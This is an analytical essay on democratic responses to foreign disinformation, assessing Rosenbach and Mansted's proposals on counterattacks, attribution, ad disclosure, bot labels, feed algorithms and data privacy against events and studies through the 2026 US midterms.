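A democracy that spreads lies also gives people a reason to distrust what it says openly. A counterattack can avoid this problem by using the truth. Evidence of a leader's hidden wealth could do more damage than a made-up story, and a government can publish it under its own name, as the United States did with intelligence about Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But Rosenbach and Mansted do not limit the counterattack to true or openly attributed information, and American agencies have not limited themselves in this way either.

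### What American operations have done

In February 2019, The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command had cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterms. A Russian news site linked to the agency said the attack damaged equipment but failed to stop the agency's work. The operation may have kept Russian trolls quiet while Americans voted and officials counted the votes. It did not discourage later campaigns. Matishak reports that, according to Warner, Russia has spread disinformation in every election cycle since 2016.

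Reuters reported in March 2024 that Trump had authorized the CIA in 2019 to run a campaign on Chinese social media. A small team used false identities to spread stories about corruption among Party officials and waste in China's overseas building programme, and leaked damaging intelligence to foreign news outlets. Former officials said that the stories were based on fact and that one aim was to make Chinese leaders waste resources hunting for intruders. The campaign closely resembled what Rosenbach and Mansted had proposed, except that it was secret and so could not serve as a public warning. Reuters could not determine whether the campaign had any effect. Chinese influence efforts continued, though there might have been more without it.

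The Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines shows how retaliation can harm the wrong people. In June 2024, Reuters reported that the American military had used fake accounts, beginning in 2020, to persuade Filipinos that China's Covid vaccine was worthless or dangerous. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. The Pentagon defended its use of social media by pointing out that China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus. But the campaign did not weaken China's control of information, and it discouraged vaccination in an allied country where China's vaccine was the first one available. Nobody has established how many people refused the vaccine because of it.

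*Unheard Voice* (2022), a report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the network analysis company Graphika, has better data on reach. It covers pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. Meta later linked the accounts it had removed to people associated with the American military. The Twitter data covered 146 accounts and nearly 300,000 posts, which averaged 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most followed accounts in the Twitter data declared their link to the American military.

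Some of these accounts were active before 2018, so Rosenbach and Mansted's claim that democracies generally leave such methods to others was already doubtful when they made it. The accounts' low reach is a more serious problem for the strategy Rosenbach and Mansted propose. If fake American accounts attract almost no attention on open platforms, a threat to use them against a heavily censored society is not very frightening.

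### Finding operations and warning the public

Rosenbach and Mansted's second recommendation, which does not depend on deterrence, is an early warning system that can identify who is behind operations like Russia's in 2016. They say American intelligence agencies reported clearly on Putin's intentions that year but gave relatively little on the specific operations, because the agencies were not set up to watch for false personas and networks of bots. The system would draw on private security firms and require technology companies to share more with the government, which the companies had been reluctant to do since Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013. The government could then name the attacker and answer with facts.

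Rosenbach and Mansted cite France and Germany as models. Hours after hackers leaked Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails in 2017, his campaign said the hackers wanted to sow "doubt and disinformation". In Germany, Angela Merkel used intelligence to warn of possible Russian interference. Rosenbach and Mansted report that many experts think this helped persuade Russia not to publish data stolen from parliament in 2015.

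Both cases are less clear than Rosenbach and Mansted suggest. The French statement came from Macron's campaign, not from an intelligence agency. A month later, the head of France's cybersecurity agency said investigators had found no trace of the Russian group that others had blamed, and the French government did not formally blame Russian military intelligence until 2025. The early warning may still have helped by making journalists cautious, but it didn't rest on firm public attribution. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows why Russia held back in Germany.

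Private researchers can now attribute some operations within about a day. On 20 October 2026, a new account on X posted videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), 15 suspected bots shared the post immediately, and three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos about 12 hours later. Researchers linked the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake videos, and X suspended the original account by late the next day.

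One video had about 857,000 views in its first 24 hours, though the human audience may have been much smaller. Bloomberg had reported days earlier that Russian operators use bots to inflate view counts, as Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) noted. The correction also came too late to stop some chatbots. Google's and Microsoft's repeated the accusation the next morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

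People outside government who make attributions lack its authority and its access to secret intelligence. The newsletter writer Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, could find no statement from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency that named Russia by the eve of the vote. Shalev is a partisan critic of Trump, and a failed search doesn't prove that no statement existed, but the apparent silence contrasts sharply with what Rosenbach and Mansted wanted.

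Official attribution also needs a government that the public can believe, and Rosenbach and Mansted had not planned for a president who might misuse its warnings. When Trump gave an address on elections in July 2026, the White House released documents with it on alleged Chinese meddling in 2020. Bower, Curlee and colleagues found no evidence in them that anyone had changed votes (*Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove*, 2026). Matishak reported that by October, Himes and Warner were asking the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA to be available on election day in case Trump made unfounded claims.

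### What the United States built and then cut

Between 2017 and 2022, the United States built much of what the second recommendation called for. Trump's second administration has dismantled a large part of it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an order accusing the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for suppressing Americans' speech.

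The FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 to investigate covert operations and share warnings with platforms. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025, saying she wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and prevent "further weaponization" of the department's powers.

The State Department's Global Engagement Center exposed foreign propaganda overseas until Congress let its authority lapse in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the successor office in April 2025 and said it had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans.

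The Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2022 to bring together reports from all the agencies. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced in August 2025 that she would move its main functions elsewhere. Her office called the center redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship.

The following March, the intelligence community's annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). When Warner asked whether this meant there was no threat, Gabbard said the agencies had seen none so far. She did appoint two officials to jointly coordinate work on election threats, The Record reported. In July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained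 that the agencies had broken the law by failing to deliver required reports. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that access later improved under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did the most practical work. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute critical of the cuts, counts more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments that CISA carried out for local election offices in 2023 and 2024. CISA also funded a centre through which those offices warned one another of threats. It ended that funding in early 2025, saying the work no longer matched the department's priorities. CISA was largely absent from that November's state elections, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). It released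 its plan for the midterms only 40 days before the vote, which election officials told ABC News was too late.

The free-speech argument has some basis. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms to expect leaks of hacked material. When the *New York Post* published emails from Hunter Biden's laptop that October, Twitter blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread, although the laptop was genuine. A federal judge and an appeals court later found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw out that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs could not show standing to sue, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Rosenbach and Mansted wanted more cooperation between intelligence agencies and technology companies, but such cooperation risks suppressing true stories.

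That is a good reason for strict rules on what officials may say to platforms, but not a good reason to stop checking a county's computers for weaknesses or passing on intelligence about Russia, because neither restricts anyone's speech. Days before the midterms, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

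The vote on 3 November passed fairly quietly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, wrote that an election security centre reported limited threats that day, though equipment failures in New York and Florida prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering. Many officials had worried more about their own federal government. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, reported that the confrontation they feared did not come, and that experts partly credited decisive Republican losses.

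Those losses make it unlikely that Russia's attacks on Democrats had a large national effect, but they are weak evidence about individual close races. The intelligence agencies do not appear to have published an assessment of foreign influence on the vote. A 2018 order by Trump gives the director of national intelligence 45 days after a federal election to assess foreign interference, so this assessment is due by 18 December.

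### Britain's planned centre

Britain is moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence "to detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). The centre could bring together work that several departments now do separately. Rosenbach and Mansted complained of a similar division in the United States. Martin also cites a New York Times report that actors linked to Iran and China had begun to run influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI. If that report is right, Rosenbach and Mansted's forecast that machines would take over the daily running of such campaigns was more accurate than OpenAI's cases suggest.

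France offers a more cautious model. Its agency Viginum, founded in 2021, acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. It doesn't investigate domestic actors or rule on whether a claim is true. Viginum has no explicit mandate to disrupt operations, so Burnham's plan sounds closer to the counterattacks that Rosenbach and Mansted had in mind. British forces have already used cyberattacks against Islamic State propaganda.

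Britain made foreign interference a crime in 2023, but prosecutors struggle to prove that a foreign state directed an operation. A centre that disrupts operations without going to court could avoid having to prove this, which is a good reason for someone outside the centre to check its work. Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform party, called the centre a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of its announcement. Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, rejects the charge and wants the centre to leave genuine speech and domestic campaigns alone. But he argues that stronger powers should come with stronger safeguards, including scrutiny by Parliament. The government has not yet decided what powers the centre will have.

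## Laws for social media platforms and personal data

Deterrence and early warning are jobs for the president and the intelligence agencies, but Rosenbach and Mansted's other two recommendations need Congress to pass laws, one for social media platforms and another for personal data. They doubt that companies that profit from clicks and data will change enough on their own. The platform law would require companies to disclose who pays for political advertisements, label bots under foreign control, and change how they rank posts.

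### Political advertisements

The Internet Research Agency bought about 3,000 Facebook advertisements for some $100,000, with no notice on them that a Russian company had paid. Rosenbach and Mansted want online political advertisements to carry at least the disclosures that the law requires in traditional media. They add that people should sometimes learn why a campaign has targeted them. Facebook introduced its own labels in 2018, but a company can drop a voluntary policy at any time.

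The Honest Ads Act, which a bipartisan group of senators first introduced in 2017, would do most of this. It would also make large platforms keep public records of ads from anyone who spends more than $500 a year on them, according to the advocacy site Modern Action. Senator Lindsey Graham, who became a sponsor in 2019, admitted that no single bill could secure elections but said "we have to start somewhere" (Roll Call's *Graham, Klobuchar introduce internet ads bill to boost transparency*, 2019). The House passed the main provisions inside larger election bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate did not. ProPublica's tracking page for the 2023 version, *S.486*, lists no action after the bill went to a Senate committee.

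In December 2022 the Federal Election Commission closed part of the gap by requiring disclaimers on more kinds of paid online advertisement. But outside groups need a disclaimer only if they openly support or oppose a candidate or ask for campaign money. Facebook said most of the Russian advertisements did not mention the election or a candidate, so this rule would not have applied to them. The Honest Ads Act would cover more, because its public records would include advertisements about national political issues.

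Even a broad disclosure rule depends on buyers telling the truth. American law already barred foreigners from buying election advertisements in 2016, and an operative who breaks that law can also invent a sponsor. Most of the Russian material was ordinary posts, which are free to publish and not covered by any advertising law. Disclosure rules can also burden the wrong people. In 2018, Maryland required websites to publish details of their political advertisers. Several newspapers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that applying the law to them violated the First Amendment.

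The European Union has gone much further. Since October 2025, its regulation has required political ads to carry labels naming the sponsor, the price and any targeting, and it bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Their withdrawal removes a channel for foreign money, but it also deprives small parties and campaign groups of a cheap way to reach voters.

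Political spending has meanwhile moved to forms that the 2017 bill was not designed for. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff proposed labels for some posts that political committees pay influencers to write, as Tani (2026) reported in *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*. He also reintroduced a bill against advertisements that use AI to misrepresent candidates, according to his office's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Generated Campaign Ads* (2026).

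### Labels for foreign bots

Rosenbach and Mansted want platforms to label foreign-controlled bots and let users block them. They point out that researchers had already built tools to detect bots, and that labelling doesn't remove anyone's speech. Readers learn that a foreign actor controls the account and can judge its posts for themselves.

California passed a law on bots in September 2018, just before Rosenbach and Mansted's paper appeared. The law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies to whoever runs the bot, and Russian intelligence officers are unlikely to comply. An earlier draft would have made platforms investigate accounts that users reported as bots. Legislators dropped this requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use such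 reports to silence or unmask anonymous speakers.

No US federal law requires platforms to label bots. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks from fake and automated accounts, but it doesn't require a label on each one. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, though this requirement is less effective against operators who don't intend to comply.

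An American labelling law might survive in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that the post office could not require Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before delivering it. But in 1987 the Court let the government classify some foreign films as "political propaganda". Rosenbach and Mansted's plan is closer to the second case, because users would decide for themselves what to block. However, the label "foreign bot" will often be a guess, which is harder to defend than a plain fact.

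The labelling proposal conflicts with the rest of Rosenbach and Mansted's paper. They expect AI to make fake personas harder to detect, yet they would require labels only on accounts that platforms "should be reasonably able" to identify as bots. They argue that this standard would force companies to keep up with the best detection methods. But as detection gets worse, the law would apply mainly to crude bots, and the most convincing ones would go unlabelled.

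Lowering the standard of proof would instead lead platforms to label many real users as bots. Suppose 1 percent of a platform's 100 million accounts are foreign bots, and its detector catches 90 percent of the bots but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The detector would correctly label 900,000 accounts and wrongly label 1.98 million, so more than two-thirds of the labels would be false. These figures are invented, but any detector has this problem when real users vastly outnumber bots.

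Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers became more likely to believe the false headlines without them. People might likewise assume that an unlabelled account is run by a human.

Platforms can still look at evidence other than the writing, such as shared devices, payment details and account creation dates. They can also label the country where an account is based, which is easier to check. X began doing this in November 2025, and users soon found popular accounts that posed as American Trump supporters but appeared to operate from abroad. X admitted that some locations were wrong, and operators can disguise where they connect from. Even so, a country label addresses the concealment that makes foreign personas harmful, and it works equally well on bots and paid staff.

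The remaining option is to ask every user to prove that they are human. Requiring users to show the platform a passport would largely end anonymity, and Rosenbach and Mansted list rules against online anonymity among China's methods of control. Platforms could instead accept "personhood credentials", which a group of researchers proposed in 2024. A trusted body would issue one credential to each person, who could use cryptography to prove that they had a credential without revealing which one.

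But somebody still has to check identities before issuing the credentials, people without documents could be shut out of online discussion, and a troll farm could rent credentials from real people. A credential also can't show who wrote a post, because its owner can paste in text from a language model. It would mostly limit how many accounts one operator could run. That would help against swarms of fake personas, but Rosenbach and Mansted wanted much more from a label.

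### Changing the algorithms

Rosenbach and Mansted want platforms to stop tuning their algorithms only for engagement (clicks, views and likes). They call this change "technically uncomplicated" but don't say what the new algorithms should favour.

Rosenbach and Mansted are right that a company can quickly change a feed, but finding a change that improves politics is harder. After the 2020 election, Meta used emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud on Facebook. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* and estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent. Meta later withdrew the measures, and some employees said it did so for the sake of growth.

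In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test the simplest alternative to algorithmic ranking, a feed that shows the newest posts first. They recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the chronological feed, while the rest kept the normal algorithm.

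On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people 43 percent fewer uncivil posts, but 68.8 percent more posts from untrustworthy sources and 15.2 percent more political content, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Judging by its usage figures, people with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

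More targeted changes on Meta's platforms did no better. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the posts Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on eight measures of attitudes. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70 percent. Attitudes did not measurably change, even among people who had seen a lot of that content.

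Bagchi and colleagues object that Meta's emergency measures altered the normal feed halfway through the experiment by Guess and colleagues. The objection matters most for the finding that the algorithm reduced the amount of untrustworthy content people saw, since Meta was suppressing such content at the time. The measures are a weaker explanation for the lack of any effect on attitudes, because researchers who removed most of that content also found no effect.

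Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that the order of posts on X can affect how users feel about the opposing party. Science published the experiment in 2025. The researchers reordered feeds with a browser extension, so they didn't need the company's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of normal use, some participants had these posts moved down their feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, others saw more of them. The team removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship, one researcher told Northeastern Global News.

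The study was completed by 1,256 people. Compared with their control groups, those who saw less hostility rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. But the confidence intervals come close to zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06), so the true effects could be tiny.

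The results probably differ partly because the treatments did. The chronological feed brought fewer insults but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. About 32 percent of the posts their participants viewed concerned politics or social issues, compared with 13.5 percent political content on Facebook, and the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little such content. They also measured feelings the day after a one-week treatment, whereas Guess and colleagues surveyed people for up to three months, by which time a small effect could have faded.

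Another explanation is that a feed algorithm can have effects that last after it is turned off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, so they could have missed an earlier effect of this kind. However, neither switch changed affective polarization, so this doesn't explain what Piccardi and colleagues found.

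In the same experiment, turning on X's algorithm made users' views of the war in Ukraine more favourable to the Kremlin, also by 0.12 standard deviations. Eady and colleagues found no such shift among people who saw Russian posts in 2016, although their study could have missed one this small. The experiment's result is awkward for Rosenbach and Mansted because an American company's ranking choices may matter more than the foreign accounts that take advantage of them.

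The longest test of better ways to rank social media posts found small benefits. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried five alternative rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to supporters of both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, but they did not improve news knowledge or reduce support for partisan violence. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, so such changes need not ruin a platform's business.

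None of these experiments measured whether foreign operations reached fewer people. They also could not show how writers would adapt if a whole platform changed its ranking, a limit that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes in the work of Guess and colleagues. If the ranking stopped favoring outrage, Russian operators might lose readers, or they might learn to write friendlier posts.

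In the United States, the law is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards, and that the government may not change the mix of posts to suit its own idea of balance. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A law against ranking purely for engagement might therefore survive, but an order to promote civil or moderate posts probably would not. In 2025 a federal appeals court let California go ahead with most of its limits on personalized feeds for children, but that ruling gives little guidance on political content for adults.

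Transparency laws are safer, but they can still fail in court. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation.

Europe has fewer constitutional limits of this kind. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce risks to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because its public archive of advertisements didn't meet the law's requirements and its paid "verified" badges misled users about who was behind an account. The right to an unprofiled feed gives people more control, but the 2020 experiments give little reason to think using it will make them less hostile.

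### Personal data as a security problem

Rosenbach and Mansted's fourth recommendation is a national law that gives private data a "high level of protection." They argue that foreign intelligence services will steal company records to train AI systems and to choose targets for information operations, which would make privacy a national security issue as well as a consumer issue.

Rosenbach and Mansted's main example is the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. They write that China stole sensitive information on 4 million people who had undergone security checks, but the office reported that the theft of background investigation records affected 21.5 million. It also reported a separate theft of personnel files on 4.2 million people. About 3.6 million people were in both groups, which makes 22.1 million in total. The background records were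 far more useful to a spy, since they listed relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The correct figure strengthens their warning, but the example is a poor argument for their law, because the files were stolen from the government and a privacy law for companies would not have protected them.

The breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company, fits better. In 2017 hackers used a known software flaw that Equifax had failed to fix to take data on about 147 million Americans. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and an FBI official said then that investigators had seen no evidence of anyone using the data. The four have not stood trial. Equifax had already agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims in the United States.

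The third case was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Trump's campaign and had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Rosenbach and Mansted wrote that nobody should be surprised if Facebook eventually confirmed that Russian intelligence had used the same data. No such confirmation has appeared. Britain's data protection regulator told the police about reports of possible access from Russia, but said in 2020 that it had found no further evidence of Russian involvement on the consultancy's servers. Internal Facebook documents made public in 2023 showed that the danger was still real, since tens of thousands of developers in China and Russia could once have obtained user data.

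Rosenbach and Mansted look to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example, though they call it "by no means a perfect model" and object to its right to be forgotten, which lets people have some information about themselves erased. They praise it for making companies invest in data protection, but it had applied for only five months when they wrote, and higher spending doesn't necessarily reduce data loss. Its most useful rule for security may be that companies should keep no more personal data than they need, since hackers can't steal what a company never stored. European regulators have also used the GDPR against foreign access to personal data. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, mainly because the company had not shown that European data was safe when staff in China viewed it.

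Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. Serious attempts in 2022 and 2024 failed amid disputes over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether it should let individuals sue. About twenty states have their own laws, including California, whose 2018 law Rosenbach and Mansted suggested as a starting point.

Washington has instead restricted the transfer of Americans' data to foreign adversaries. Adversaries often don't need to steal this data, because American brokers sell it. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought records on American military personnel for as little as 12 cents each. A 2024 act forbids brokers to sell sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans or limits a wider range of deals, including some with suppliers and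 investors, and also covers Cuba and Venezuela. The rule generally applies only to bulk data, such as the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices or health records on more than 10,000 people, but it covers government-related data in any amount.

These measures reflect Rosenbach and Mansted's security argument but leave out most of the privacy protections they wanted. American companies can still collect nearly as much personal data as before, and poorly defended databases are just as exposed to hackers. The security argument has also succeeded in court. When the Supreme Court in January 2025 upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, it relied on the risk to users' data, not on the fear that China would manipulate what they saw.

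### Data as a strategic resource

In *The Geopolitics of Information*, a 2019 essay for the Belfer Center, Rosenbach and Mansted focus on data and argue that any information can now be strategic, because software that recognizes friends in photographs can also help an army find targets, and a fitness tracker can expose an official to blackmail. In 1998 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had distinguished between free, commercial and strategic information, and governments were supposed to care only about the strategic kind, such as state secrets. Rosenbach and Mansted also warn that an attacker could quietly alter data instead of stealing it, corrupting the decisions that machines base on it.

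As their diagnosis broadened, Rosenbach and Mansted proposed more policies. Besides a privacy law, they call in the essay for stronger encryption, limits on foreign ownership, faster broadband, more visas for skilled workers and perhaps new antitrust laws. Some of these aims conflict. They want American firms to compete in a field where, by their own account, more data makes better products, but they also want those firms to collect less data without consent. They put consent first but don't say how much competitiveness they would give up for it.

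They also became more careful about striking back. In the Belfer essay, they say cyber operations should disable an adversary's systems "rather than relying on counter-propaganda or manipulation". *How to Win the Battle Over Data*, which Foreign Affairs published later in 2019 and the magazine Majalla reprinted, proposes exposing real bribery and election meddling by China and Russia. It also corrects the number of people affected by the personnel breach to "more than 22 million".

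In the same article, Rosenbach and Mansted admit that a plan of this kind "can sound, or indeed become, Orwellian" under the wrong leaders. The warning is fair, but good leadership is a weak safeguard, because a law stays in force when the leaders change. Ten years after the Chinese breach, the Office of Personnel Management's files faced a danger from inside the government. In early 2025 the agency gave staff of Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, access to its records. That June a federal judge found that the agency had probably broken privacy law and had bypassed its own cybersecurity practices.
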